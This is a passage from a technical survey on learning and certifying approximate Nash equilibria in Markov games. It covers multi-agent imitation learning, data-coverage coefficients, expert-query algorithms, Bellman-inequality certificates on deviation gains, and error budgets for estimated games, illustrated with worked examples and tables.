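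They also estimated $\delta$ numerically in a game of tag on a two-by-three grid, where the players swap roles after each catch and $\gamma=0.8$. They computed an equilibrium of a version with an entropy bonus, which rewards players for randomising, and added noise to it at 400 levels between 0 and 0.4. They estimated the cloning error of each noisy policy from 2,000 episodes and computed the best responses by value iteration. Both $\delta$ and the Nash gap tended to rise with the cloning error, and the gap stayed below the bound.

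The bound is loose in this test, as acknowledged in the paper. At $\gamma=0.8$ the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 25, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is uninformative once $4\varepsilon+\delta$ reaches 0.2. The noise also affected every state, so the test didn't cover the worst case, in which all the errors are in states the expert rarely visits.

### Data on one player's deviations

A different way to bound the gap is to compare the states that a deviation reaches with the states in the data. Let $\pi_i^*$ be player $i$'s best response to the learned opponents, and let $C$ be the largest value, over players and states, of

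$$\frac{d^{\,\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^E}(s)}{d^E(s)}.$$

This is a concentrability coefficient. It resembles the mismatch coefficient for gradients, but its numerator counts visits when player $i$ plays the deviation against the expert's opponents. In the three-part split of the gain, the first part is at most the opponents' average error over these visits, divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Weighting by the expert's visits instead costs a factor of $C$, so

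$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)\le\frac{\big(n+(n-1)C\big)\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Under dominance, the expert's own policy can serve as the best response. It visits the same states as the expert, so $C=1$, and we recover the earlier bound.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, use this argument to find how much data behavioural cloning needs in two-player zero-sum games. With $N$ recorded runs, $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player, the gap is at most of order

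$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithms. They also construct games in which $C$ is infinite, and show that no method that only receives recordings can bring the gap below a constant multiple of $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data and full knowledge of the transitions.

The need for data on deviations was already known in offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include rewards and can come from any policies. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, give an example with two one-round games, in which player 1 receives the payoff shown and player 2 wants it to be small:

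| | Player 2 chooses $b_1$ | Player 2 chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 chooses $a_2$ | 0 in the first game, 1 in the second | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ in the first game and $(a_2,b_2)$ in the second. If the data contain every combination except $(a_2,b_1)$, nobody can tell which game produced them. Whatever policies a learner chooses, the two players' gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the games, so one player can gain at least 0.125. If both players choose their actions with equal probability, the total is exactly 0.25 in both games.

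The missing entry gives the payoff when player 1 deviates from the first equilibrium or player 2 deviates from the second. Cui and Du conclude that the data must cover all unilateral deviations, in which one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays any policy, and they prove that this coverage is also sufficient. For games of $H$ rounds, their algorithm learns policies with a gap of order $\sqrt{C^*SABH^3/N}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions. The coefficient $C^*$ compares the frequencies of states and joint actions under any unilateral deviation with those in the data.

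*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) points out that a single agent needs much less coverage, because data that cover only an optimal policy are enough to find one. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022) extends the coefficient to games with more than two players and arbitrary rewards.

Cui and Du's requirement holds for the worst case. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a matrix game where learning takes substantially less data than unilateral coverage suggests, because covering one optimistically estimated best response is sometimes enough. A more practical difficulty is that the coefficient depends on the equilibrium, which the learner doesn't know. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) criticizes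 this circularity and bases its coverage condition on a reference policy instead.

### Why covering the expert's best responses is not enough

Freihaut and colleagues' first bound uses best responses to the learned policies. They suggested that, with unlimited data, the bound's coefficient would approach its value for the expert, and that cloning should therefore work well when each expert policy is the unique best response to the other.

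The stay-or-go game shows why this can fail. Stay is player 1's only best response to Keep, and it leads to no states outside the data, so the coefficient for the expert is 1. But if the learned player 2 shares in $s_1$, the best response is Go, which leads directly to a state that the data never cover, no matter how many recordings of Stay with Keep are added.

In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (October 2025), Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues established this limit for zero-sum games, using a game with three states. From the first state, player 2 chooses between a state that pays nothing and a state with a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. At equilibrium, player 2 avoids matching pennies, so a learner can't see how player 1 would play it. If player 1's learned policy plays it badly, player 2 can gain by going there. Freihaut and colleagues call this deviation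 irrational because it would lose against player 1's equilibrium policy.

The coefficient that matters is therefore $C_{\max}$, the largest value over best responses to any policies, including bad ones. They prove that any learner with only recordings needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

recorded runs, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the target Nash gap. The proof compares two versions of matching pennies whose values differ by about $\varepsilon$. Telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of play in that state, which appears in only about one run in $C_{\max}$.

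If the recordings never include that state, $C_{\max}$ is infinite, although the coefficient for the expert is finite. The players' gains from deviating then add up to at least $(H-1)/60$ in a game of $H$ rounds with rewards between −1 and 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, one player can gain at least $(H-1)/240$. This is a small fraction of the range of possible total rewards, but no amount of data reduces it.

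Behavioural cloning needs on the order of $H^4SA\,C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs, so no other method that uses only recordings can have a better dependence on $\varepsilon$. Another method might still improve on the square of $C_{\max}$ and on the factors for the size of the game. $C_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even in a small grid world, so a user can seldom tell in advance whether cloning will work.

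### Asking the expert

The lower bound assumes that the learner can't ask the expert what it would do in a given state. If the learner can ask this in any state that comes up during training, it no longer depends on which states the expert happened to visit. In the stay-or-go game, a learner could send player 1 to $s_1$ and find out from the expert that player 2 chooses Keep there.

Two algorithms from the earlier paper by Freihaut and colleagues search for informative states in different ways. MAIL-BRO uses an oracle, a routine that returns a best response to the current learned policies. It plays this response, asks the expert for an action in a state that comes up, and moves the learned policy towards the answer. MURMAIL does without the oracle. It trains the deviating player to reach states where the learned policy $\pi_i$ and the expert disagree most. The reward for this training comes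 from two independent answers $a$ and $a'$ by the expert:

$$\mathbf 1\{a=a'\}-2\pi_i(a\mid s)+\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid s)^2.$$

Its expected value is the squared Euclidean distance between the two policies in that state, so the learner can estimate the disagreement without knowing the expert's probabilities.

The later algorithm, MAIL-WARM, explores before it imitates. It fixes one player to the expert's policy and trains the other to reach each state at each round, ignoring the game's real rewards. It then records the expert's actions during this exploration, repeats the process with the roles swapped, and applies standard behavioural cloning to the new data. If no deviation can reach a state with more than a tiny probability, that state hardly affects the gap. For all other states, exploration keeps the coverage ratio below $2SAH$, regardless of which states the original equilibrium visits.

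The methods' requirements compare as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\varepsilon$ is the target gap and $A$ is the larger of the two players' action counts.

| Method | Expert data needed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | $H^4SA\,C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Finite $C_{\max}$ |
| MAIL-BRO | $SA^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^4)$ | Queries and a best-response oracle |
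| MURMAIL | $S^4A^5/((1-\gamma)^{12}\varepsilon^8)$ | Queries |
| MAIL-WARM | $H^7S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Queries |

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, replacing $\varepsilon^{-8}$ with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ reduces the requirement by a factor of a million. But with two states, two actions and ten rounds, the formula for MAIL-WARM still gives about 64 billion queries, so these guarantees describe how the number of queries grows rather than a practical number to plan for.

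Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods in a three-by-three grid where two agents race to a goal. The agents' positions give 72 states. With behavioural cloning, the gap stayed roughly constant as the data grew, though it was lower when the recordings came from a mixture of equilibria that visited more states. Both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

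Earlier methods by Tang and colleagues also require either coverage or queries to the expert. If the expert visits every state with frequency at least $\beta$, the guarantee for behavioural cloning worsens in proportion to $1/\beta$. Their MALICE algorithm removes this factor by reweighting the data, and BLADES queries the expert instead of assuming coverage. Both algorithms consider every possible deviation, which takes time exponential in the number of states.

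### Other repairs and their costs

Queries require an expert who can answer them, which is available for a solved board game but not for a collection of old driving records. The alternative is to record deviations in advance. Suppose that in 1 percent of the recorded runs of the stay-or-go game, player 1 goes at once while player 2 keeps to the equilibrium. Then $s_1$ takes up 0.9 percent of recorded time, against 90 percent under the best deviation, so the coverage ratio is 100. In each of these runs, player 1 forgoes the 5 that staying would have earned, an average loss of 0.05 per run over all the data. Halving the ratio doubles this loss. Recording deviations may be unacceptable where a bad move can injure someone.

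Entropy regularisation makes the expert itself explore. Each player receives a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its own action probabilities, so every action keeps some probability. Bergerault and colleagues found in the game of tag that a larger $\tau$ tended to lower $\delta$, though they caution that this doesn't necessarily lower the Nash gap. The regularised equilibrium is also only an approximate equilibrium of the original game. With at most $A$ actions per player, the bonus totals at most $\tau\ln A/(1-\gamma)$, so a player can gain at most that much by deviating.

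A little regularisation may not provide useful coverage. In the stay-or-go game at $\tau=0.1$, going lowers player 1's payoff by about 5, so player 1 goes with a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$ per round. No dataset of realistic size would contain $s_1$. At $\tau=1$, the probability is 0.047 and play spends 30 percent of its discounted time in $s_1$, but the regularised equilibrium has a Nash gap of 0.85 in the original game.

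A learner can also generalise to unseen states if it knows how they resemble the ones it has seen. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and assumes that rewards and transitions, averaged over the expert opponents' actions, are linear in these features. The data then have to cover only the features, and the new coefficient is never larger than $C_{\max}$. This coefficient would reach its minimum of 1 if all states had the same features. However, such features can describe only games where actions don't influence the next state, so good features must still distinguish states that differ in relevant ways.

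The grid experiments of Viano and colleagues show that such features are hard to choose. Cloning failed with a separate feature for each state and action, and with 80 hand-designed features based on the agents' relative positions. With features from a linear neural network, its gap went to zero. Their interactive algorithm succeeded with both feature sets on which cloning had failed. The number of queries it needs is on the order of $H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, omitting a factor for the size of the linear model's coefficients, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

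They also tested a version with deep neural networks, using perfect solvers for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4 as experts. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the interactive method closed the Nash gap, while plain cloning didn't. In Connect4, the first player can always force a win, but computing the exact gap is intractable, so they measured the learned first player's win rate against various opponents. Against the noisiest version of the solver, the interactive learner won 97 percent of games and plain cloning won 54 percent. Against an opponent trained to approximate a best response, the rates were 21 percent and zero. Perfect play would have won every game, so even the interactive learner missed about four wins in five, a flaw that was hard to see from its results against weaker opponents.

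## Computing an upper bound on the gain from a known or estimated game

Imitation learners usually work without the rules of the game. When both the rules and the players' policies are known, each player's deviation gain is exactly the value of their best response minus their current value. If the rules are only estimates, or the game is too large to list in full, a similar calculation still gives an upper bound.

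### Why checking is easier than finding

Suppose every player has settled on a stationary policy in a known finite game. Player $i$'s best-response values then solve a linear program: make $\sum_s U(s)$ as small as possible, subject to

$$U(s)\ge \bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,U(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a_i.$$

Solving a linear program takes polynomial time, and solving a system of linear equations gives player $i$'s current values. Doing both for every player gives the Nash gap. With many players, the slowest step is averaging over the others' joint actions, but the reward table that defines the game grows just as quickly with the number of players.

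A simpler method is to start with $U(s)=1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. $U$ never falls below the best-response values, and after $k$ rounds it exceeds them by at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Getting within 0.01 takes 66 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 917 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Finding an approximate equilibrium, by contrast, is PPAD-hard. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this even for games in which two players take turns, $\gamma=1/2$, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed constant.

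PPAD, the class of search problems from the previous section, is defined by a problem about a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point where a path begins, the problem is to find another point where a path begins or ends. There must be one, but the network can have exponentially many points, so following the path may take exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem is impossible. Hardness also concerns the worst case, so many particular games may be easy.

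The constant-$\varepsilon$ result applies to equilibria that hold from every state. For equilibria from a starting distribution, Daskalakis and colleagues proved hardness when $\varepsilon$ is inversely proportional to the number of states. Hardness at a constant $\varepsilon$ in this case depends on an additional conjecture, "PCP for PPAD".

Their proof encodes arithmetic in games. The probability of choosing one of two actions in a state represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of states have rewards that force one state's number, in any approximate equilibrium, to be close to a weighted sum of two others or to indicate which of two others is larger. These groups can be connected in loops, so an equilibrium must satisfy a system of mutually dependent equations.

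Jin and colleagues proved hardness for turn-taking games with many players, each of whom controls a single state. They also showed that the general problem of finding a stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, so it is no harder than the hardest problems in that class. Working backwards from the last round and picking the best action for the player to move quickly solves a turn-taking game with a fixed number of rounds. The same method works for discounted games with a moderate effective horizon, but the resulting policies depend on the round number. The difficulty in turn-taking games comes from requiring the same rule for a state in every round.

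The check doesn't depend on how the policies were found, so it makes sense to look for them with whatever heuristic or training method seems promising and check the result afterwards.

### A function that bounds the best response

Any function $U$ that satisfies the linear program's constraints is at least as large as the best-response value in every state, even if it doesn't minimise the objective. Let $T_i^*$ again stand for the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so that the constraints are $U\ge T_i^*U$. Raising the values fed into $T_i^*$ never lowers its output, so applying it repeatedly to both sides gives $U\ge T_i^*U\ge T_i^*T_i^*U\ge\cdots$. This sequence decreases towards the best-response value, which therefore can't exceed $U$.

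If the constraints fail by at most $\eta$, add $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ to $U$ in every state. This raises the left-hand side of each constraint by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ and the right-hand side by only $\gamma$ times as much. The difference is exactly $\eta$, so the constraints now hold, and

$$g_i(\pi;s)\le U(s)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}-V_i^\pi(s).$$

Similarly, if in every state a function $L$ is at most the current policy's expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $L$ at the next state, then $L$ is a lower bound on the current value, $L\le V_i^\pi$. Together, $U$ and $L$ are enough to certify a bound on player $i$'s gain from deviating, and verifying them takes one pass through the states and actions.

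In the stay-or-go game with $q=0.6$, player 1 always stays, which is worth 5. Take $U(s_0)=5.4$ and $U(s_1)=6$ for player 1:

- In $s_0$, Stay gives $0.5+0.9\times5.4=5.36$, which is below 5.4.
- In $s_0$, Go gives $0+0.9\times6=5.4$.
- In $s_1$, player 1 has no choice and gets $0.6+0.9\times6=6$.

All three conditions hold, so player 1 can't gain more than $5.4-5=0.4$ from $s_0$. For player 2, $U(s_0)=0$ and $U(s_1)=10$ satisfy the same conditions, so player 2 can gain nothing from $s_0$ and at most 6 from $s_1$. Both players' bounds equal their true gains. The one-step test is the special case where $U$ is the current value and $\eta$ is the largest advantage, and it gives a looser bound of 4 for player 1.

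The conditions must hold in every state, including those never reached in play. For example, suppose $U(s_0)=U(s_1)=5$ for player 1. In $s_0$ the condition holds, since Stay gives exactly 5 and Go gives 4.5, so checking only $s_0$ would suggest that player 1 can gain nothing. In $s_1$ it fails, because $0.6+0.9\times5=5.1$, which exceeds 5. Correcting for this violation of 0.1 adds $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$ to the bound. A neural network can propose a good $U$ for a huge game, but testing the inequality on only a sample of states can miss such violations.

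### When the game itself is an estimate

Now suppose we estimate the game from data. In every state and for every joint action, the estimated reward is within $e_r$ of the true reward, and the estimated distribution of the next state is within $e_P$ of the true distribution in total variation. We solve the estimated game and want to know how much a player can gain by deviating from that solution in the true game.

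The certificate handles this directly. Let $\hat V_i^\dagger$ be player $i$'s best-response value in the estimated game, and let $\mathrm{sp}(U)$ be the spread of a function $U$, its largest value minus its smallest. Moving $e_P$ of probability between next states changes the average of $\hat V_i^\dagger$ by at most $e_P\,\mathrm{sp}(\hat V_i^\dagger)$. In the true game, $\hat V_i^\dagger$ therefore satisfies the constraints with a slack of at most $e_r+\gamma e_P\,\mathrm{sp}(\hat V_i^\dagger)$. The same reasoning bounds the current value from below. If $\hat g_i$ is the gain in the estimated game, then

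$$g_i(\pi;s)\le\hat g_i(\pi;s)+\frac{2e_r+\gamma e_P\big[\mathrm{sp}(\hat V_i^\dagger)+\mathrm{sp}(\hat V_i^\pi)\big]}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subramanian and colleagues proved a bound of this form for approximate equilibria of an estimated game. They name Whitt (1980) as the closest earlier result. Whitt allowed the approximate game to have different states and actions from the original, and likewise showed that approximate equilibria of the approximate game are also approximate equilibria of the original, with an explicit error.

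If we know nothing about the spreads except that values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bound on the extra gain becomes

$$\frac{2e_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma e_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Subramanian and colleagues tested their bound on a game with two players, three states and two actions each, at $\gamma=0.9$. Their approximate game had $e_r=0.01$ and $e_P=0.05$. They computed an exact equilibrium of the approximate game and measured the gains in the original. In plain sums, which are ten times their normalised figures, the results are:

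| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual gain from any state | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Bound using the spread of values | 0.341 | 0.299 |
| Bound without the spread | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The bound that uses the spread is about 6 times too large for one player and 11 times too large for the other, which is good for this subject. It works this well because play mixes quickly between the states, so the starting state hardly matters. The spreads are only 0.157 and 0.110, although each value is above 6. Without the spreads, the bound rises to almost the full range of values.

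### How many samples the estimate needs

Subramanian and colleagues also asked how much data is enough when rewards are known and a simulator can produce a random next state for any state and joint action. In plain sums, their sharper theorem needs on the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for each state and joint action, leaving out logarithms. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ requires a thousand times as many. The number of joint actions also multiplies with each added player.

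The target for the three-state game was a gap of at most 1 with 99 percent probability. A formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, requires 11,122,695 samples per state and joint action. The sharper formula requires 833,348, or about ten million in all, if its unspecified constant is 64, the smallest value the proof allows. In 1,000 simulated runs with this much data, most gaps were below 0.001.

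The proof is weak where it applies single-agent sampling bounds to each player's induced decision problem as though the other players had fixed their policies before the sampling, because those policies come from the same samples. Someone who only wants to check a result can avoid this problem by using fresh data. They can first fix the policies and the functions $U$ and $L$, then draw $n$ new samples for each state and joint action to estimate the expected next values of $U$ and $L$.

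For the three-state game there are 12 combinations of state and joint action, two players and two functions, so 48 averages have to be right. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99 percent probability, sampling error adds at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\mathrm{sp}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(48/0.01)}{2n}}$$

to the bound on the gain, where $\mathrm{sp}$ is the larger of the two functions' spreads. With the worst possible spread of 10, keeping this below 1 takes about 137,000 samples per combination. With a spread of 0.157 it takes 34. The comparison with 833,348 isn't quite fair, since finding a good $U$ also takes data, and any slack that the new samples reveal has to go into the bound. Still, most of the cost in the general formulas comes from guarding against a spread that this game doesn't have.

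### Transition probabilities known only within intervals

Sometimes we know only a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, for instance from a confidence interval. The certificate still works if each constraint holds for the least favourable probabilities within these limits. To find them for $U$, we set each next state's probability to its lower limit, then raise the probabilities to their upper limits one at a time, starting with the state where $U$ is highest, until the total reaches one. For $L$, we start with the state where $L$ is lowest.

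This approach can give a loose bound because it can evaluate the best response and the current policy under different probabilities, although both play the same game. Suppose the stay-or-go game has an extra opening round without rewards, after which play reaches $s_0$ with some probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1 and otherwise ends. With $q=0.6$, the best response is worth $0.9p\times5.4=4.86p$ and staying is worth $4.5p$, so the gain is $0.36p$, which is at most 0.36. Subtracting the lowest current value, 2.25 (at $p=0.5$), from the highest best-response value, 4.86 (at $p=1$), gives a bound of 2.61.

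He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use a definition that avoids this. Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of transition probabilities that the intervals allow. A joint policy is a robust ε-equilibrium if

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\max_{\pi_i'}\Big[V_{i,P}^{\pi_i',\pi_{-i}}(s)-V_{i,P}^{\pi}(s)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

for every player and state, with the same $P$ in both values. They show that it is enough to consider deterministic deviations. Their test then solves one interval decision problem per player, in which the probabilities take whichever allowed values most favour the deviation. The paper covers two players and replaces discounting with objectives such as the probability of reaching a target or the total reward collected on the way there.

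A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every game within the intervals has an equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses between one action that wins a prize of 1 with probability 0.5 and another that wins it with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Whichever action the player chooses, the other might be better by 0.1. Choosing each half the time reduces the largest possible gain to 0.05, which is the lowest any policy can achieve. Intervals can therefore limit how small a gap anyone can certify.

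He and Parker built their method into PRISM-games, a program for verifying stochastic games. The running times below cover finding an equilibrium as well as testing it, on a laptop-class processor:

| Benchmark | States | Probabilities known exactly | Probabilities within intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot coordination | 3,970 | 1.03 s | 54.74 s |
| Robot coordination, larger grid | 20,450 | 8.55 s | 2,895.60 s |
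| Aloha network protocol | 413,035 | 3.96 s | 3,306.24 s |

In two-player zero-sum games, using the intervals at most doubled the running time on nearly all benchmarks, and the method handled more than two million states within two hours. With general rewards, the method may have to list every equilibrium of a small matrix game in each state and then run the robust test on each candidate. Listing the equilibria takes exponential time in the worst case.

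### Exploring part of a game tree

Some games have too many states to go through, or can only be studied by playing them. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) work with extensive-form games, which describe play as a tree of moves and can include hidden information such as private cards. They explore only part of the tree and, wherever they stop, record a lower and an upper limit on each player's payoff from there on.

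One can check a set of strategies by computing each player's best-response value with the upper limits in place of the unexplored parts, then subtracting that player's value under the current strategies, computed with the lower limits. If the difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every player, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the entire game, whatever the players do in the unexplored parts. The check works for any number of players and takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

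We can apply this to the stay-or-go game with $q=0.6$ by listing the first $k$ rounds of play. Later rewards are worth between 0 and $10\times0.9^k$. If player 1 always stays, the bound on player 1's gain is $0.4+9\times0.9^k$ for $k\geq9$. With 50 rounds, the bound is 0.446, but the tree has $2^{50}$ endpoints, about a quadrillion, compared with the two numbers needed for the state-based certificate. The tree is this large because every sequence of Share and Keep is a separate history. Trees are the better choice when play rarely returns to the same situation, or when hidden information leaves players with no shared state to condition on.

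Some games have small certificates because of their structure. In a zero-sum game without chance or hidden information, where players alternate and always have the same number of moves, a tree with $N$ endpoints has an exact certificate with about $\sqrt N$ nodes. This certificate is the part of the tree that alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, would visit if it tried the best move first at every node.

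Hidden information can make small certificates impossible. In Zhang and Sandholm's counterexample, two players play matching pennies for $T$ rounds. Player 2 learns player 1's choice after each round, but player 1 learns nothing. The players must randomise in almost every round, so a certificate can omit very few branches. Its size is at least of order $N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$, which is close to the size $N$ of the whole tree when $\varepsilon$ is small.

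For two-player zero-sum games they also give a way to decide where to explore. It solves the explored part twice, once with the upper limits on player 1's payoff and once with the lower ones, and combines the strategies in which each player is optimistic. It then expands the unexplored points that these strategies reach, and stops if there are none. At that point the explored part contains an exact equilibrium. After removing unnecessary nodes, Zhang and Sandholm obtained these sizes:

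| Game | Nodes in the game | Nodes in the certificate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, player 2 sees each bid | 2,006,323 | 4,438 | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 171,343 | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 1,388,172 | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 105,769 | 3.0% |

Goofspiel is a bidding game with cards. The version of Leduc poker used here is infinite because it has no limit on raises, so the table counts only play with up to 12 raises in a row. The search never had to go beyond 12 raises in a row.

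When chance probabilities are estimated from samples and every expected payoff is accurate to within $\varepsilon_0$, the certified gap grows by at most $2\varepsilon_0$. Zhang and Sandholm note that, in principle, the samples should be redrawn whenever the explored part of the game changes, for the same reason that a state-based check needs fresh data.

### Merging similar states

Another way to shrink a game is to treat similar states as one. Ishibashi, Abe and Iwasaki (2024), in *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games*, study this for two-player zero-sum games. They merge states only if, for every joint action, the action's equilibrium values in those states differ by at most $\varepsilon_A$. They then solve the smaller game and use its equilibrium policies in the original. From any state, the two players' gains add up to at most

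$$\frac{12\,\varepsilon_A}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is $12{,}000\,\varepsilon_A$, so it is informative only when $\varepsilon_A$ is below about 0.0008. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon_A$ must be below about 0.000008. Deciding which states to merge also requires the equilibrium values of the original game, which the abstraction was supposed to help compute. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest alternating between estimating the values and refining which states are merged.

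For checking, we can skip the formula and use a $U$ with the same value in all merged states. Suppose the stay-or-go game had a thousand versions of $s_0$, with rewards for staying between 0.49 and 0.51, and play moved unpredictably among them while player 1 stayed. We keep $q=0.6$ and set $U=5.4$ in all of them and $U(s_1)=6$. Staying gives at most $0.51+0.9\times5.4=5.37$ and going gives 5.4, so the conditions hold everywhere. Always staying is worth at least 4.9, so player 1 can gain at most 0.5. We needed only the range of the rewards to verify this. The formula above doesn't cover games with general rewards, but it would give a bound of 240 for a difference of 0.02.

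### Players who remember only a limited window

So far we have assumed that players see the state. If they see only signals about it, a best response may depend on the entire history, and the gain from deviating is harder to compute because a player facing fixed opponents no longer has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) bounds what players lose by basing their decisions only on the last $\ell$ rounds of information.

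One approach replaces the original game with a finite one whose states are windows of the last $\ell$ rounds of shared information. An equilibrium of this smaller game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, even against deviations that use unlimited memory. The guarantee requires information from before the window to have less and less influence on what players believe about the state and each other's private information, and on what becomes public next. If a secret drawn at the start affects rewards forever and the players learn about it only gradually, there may be no fixed window length that is enough.

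Sang and Maheshwari give an example in which this influence shrinks geometrically. One player steers a hidden state, everyone sees a noisy public signal of it, and the other players have private information that is drawn anew each round. Let $\tau$ be the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from two hidden states under the same action. Multiply $\tau$ by the largest factor by which a signal's probability can differ between hidden states, and call the result $\alpha$. If $\alpha<1$, and we shift rewards to lie between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, which leaves all gains unchanged, their theorem gives

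$$\mathrm{Gap}\le\frac{5\,\alpha^\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a window of 13 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 19 rounds at $\gamma=0.99$. The window grows only logarithmically with the effective horizon, so this bound is far less sensitive to $\gamma$ than most others.

The size of the smaller game is the problem. If two actions and two public signals are possible each round, there are $4^{13}$ windows of length 13, about 67 million. In general, each move in the smaller game is a table that assigns an action to every possible window of private information. With two possible private signals per round, the table has 8,192 entries, so a player with two actions has $2^{8192}$ tables to choose from.

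### One error budget

In practice several of these errors occur together. Suppose we have an estimated game, a set of learned policies, and a function $U$ that satisfies player $i$'s constraints in the estimated game up to a slack of $\eta$. Suppose also that in every state the other players' true policies are within total variation distance $d$ of the ones we assumed. Finally, suppose we run the true policies in the real game from state $s$, and the average return $\hat V$ exceeds player $i$'s true value by at most $e_V$.

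Only one step is new. For a fixed $U$, the reward plus the discounted next value varies by at most $1+\gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(U)$ across joint actions, so misjudging the others' policies by $d$ changes its average by at most $d$ times that. Adding up the slacks gives

$$g_i(\pi;s)\le U(s)-\hat V(s)+e_V+\frac{\eta+e_r+\gamma e_P\,\mathrm{sp}(U)+d\,\big(1+\gamma\,\mathrm{sp}(U)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the spread of $U$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the last term becomes $d/(1-\gamma)^2$. This is half of what we found earlier for the effect of misjudged opponents on a deviation gain, because here we measure the current value directly instead of computing it against the assumed policies. If nobody can run the real game, we must compute the current value from the model too, and the reward, transition and policy errors count twice.

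For a numerical example, let $\eta$, $e_r$, $e_P$ and $d$ all be 0.001, and estimate the current value from 100,000 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99 percent probability, $e_V$ is at most $0.0048/(1-\gamma)$. (Real runs have to stop at some point, but with rewards that are never negative this only lowers $\hat V$ and makes the bound more cautious.) With the worst possible spread, the terms are:

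| Source of error | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the current value | 0.048 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Bellman slack | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rewards | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Transition probabilities | 0.09 | 9.9 | 999 |
| Other players' policies | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 0.26 | 20.6 | 2,006 |
| Largest possible gain | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The errors in the current value, the slack and the rewards grow in proportion to the effective horizon, as does the range of values, so they remain a constant share of that range. Errors in the transition probabilities and policies grow with the square of the horizon. They dominate at $\gamma=0.99$ and make the bound useless at $\gamma=0.999$. They would remain a constant share of the range only if $e_P$ and $d$ shrank in proportion to $1-\gamma$.

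The total error is smaller if $U$ has a small spread. In the stay-or-go game with $q=0.6$, being in $s_1$ is worth only 0.6 more to player 1 than being in $s_0$ at any of these discount factors, because player 1 can move there whenever it likes. With that spread, the total error is 0.089 at $\gamma=0.9$, 0.90 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 9.0 at $\gamma=0.999$, while the true gains from $s_0$ are 0.4, 9.4 and 99.4. The largest error is now the one in the current value, and a hundred times as many runs would cut it to a tenth.

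The easiest way to improve a certificate for a long game is often to measure how much $U$ actually varies between states. The policy term disappears if the policies are programs that we can inspect and run, because $d$ is then zero. It remains when the opponents are people or other companies' systems. An imitation learner's average error on recorded play can't replace $d$, which has to hold in every state. For large neural-network policies in games with too many states to sweep, there may be no practical way to verify $U$. Developers often train an opponent instead, which gives only a lower bound on the gain.

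## Training an opponent to find profitable deviations

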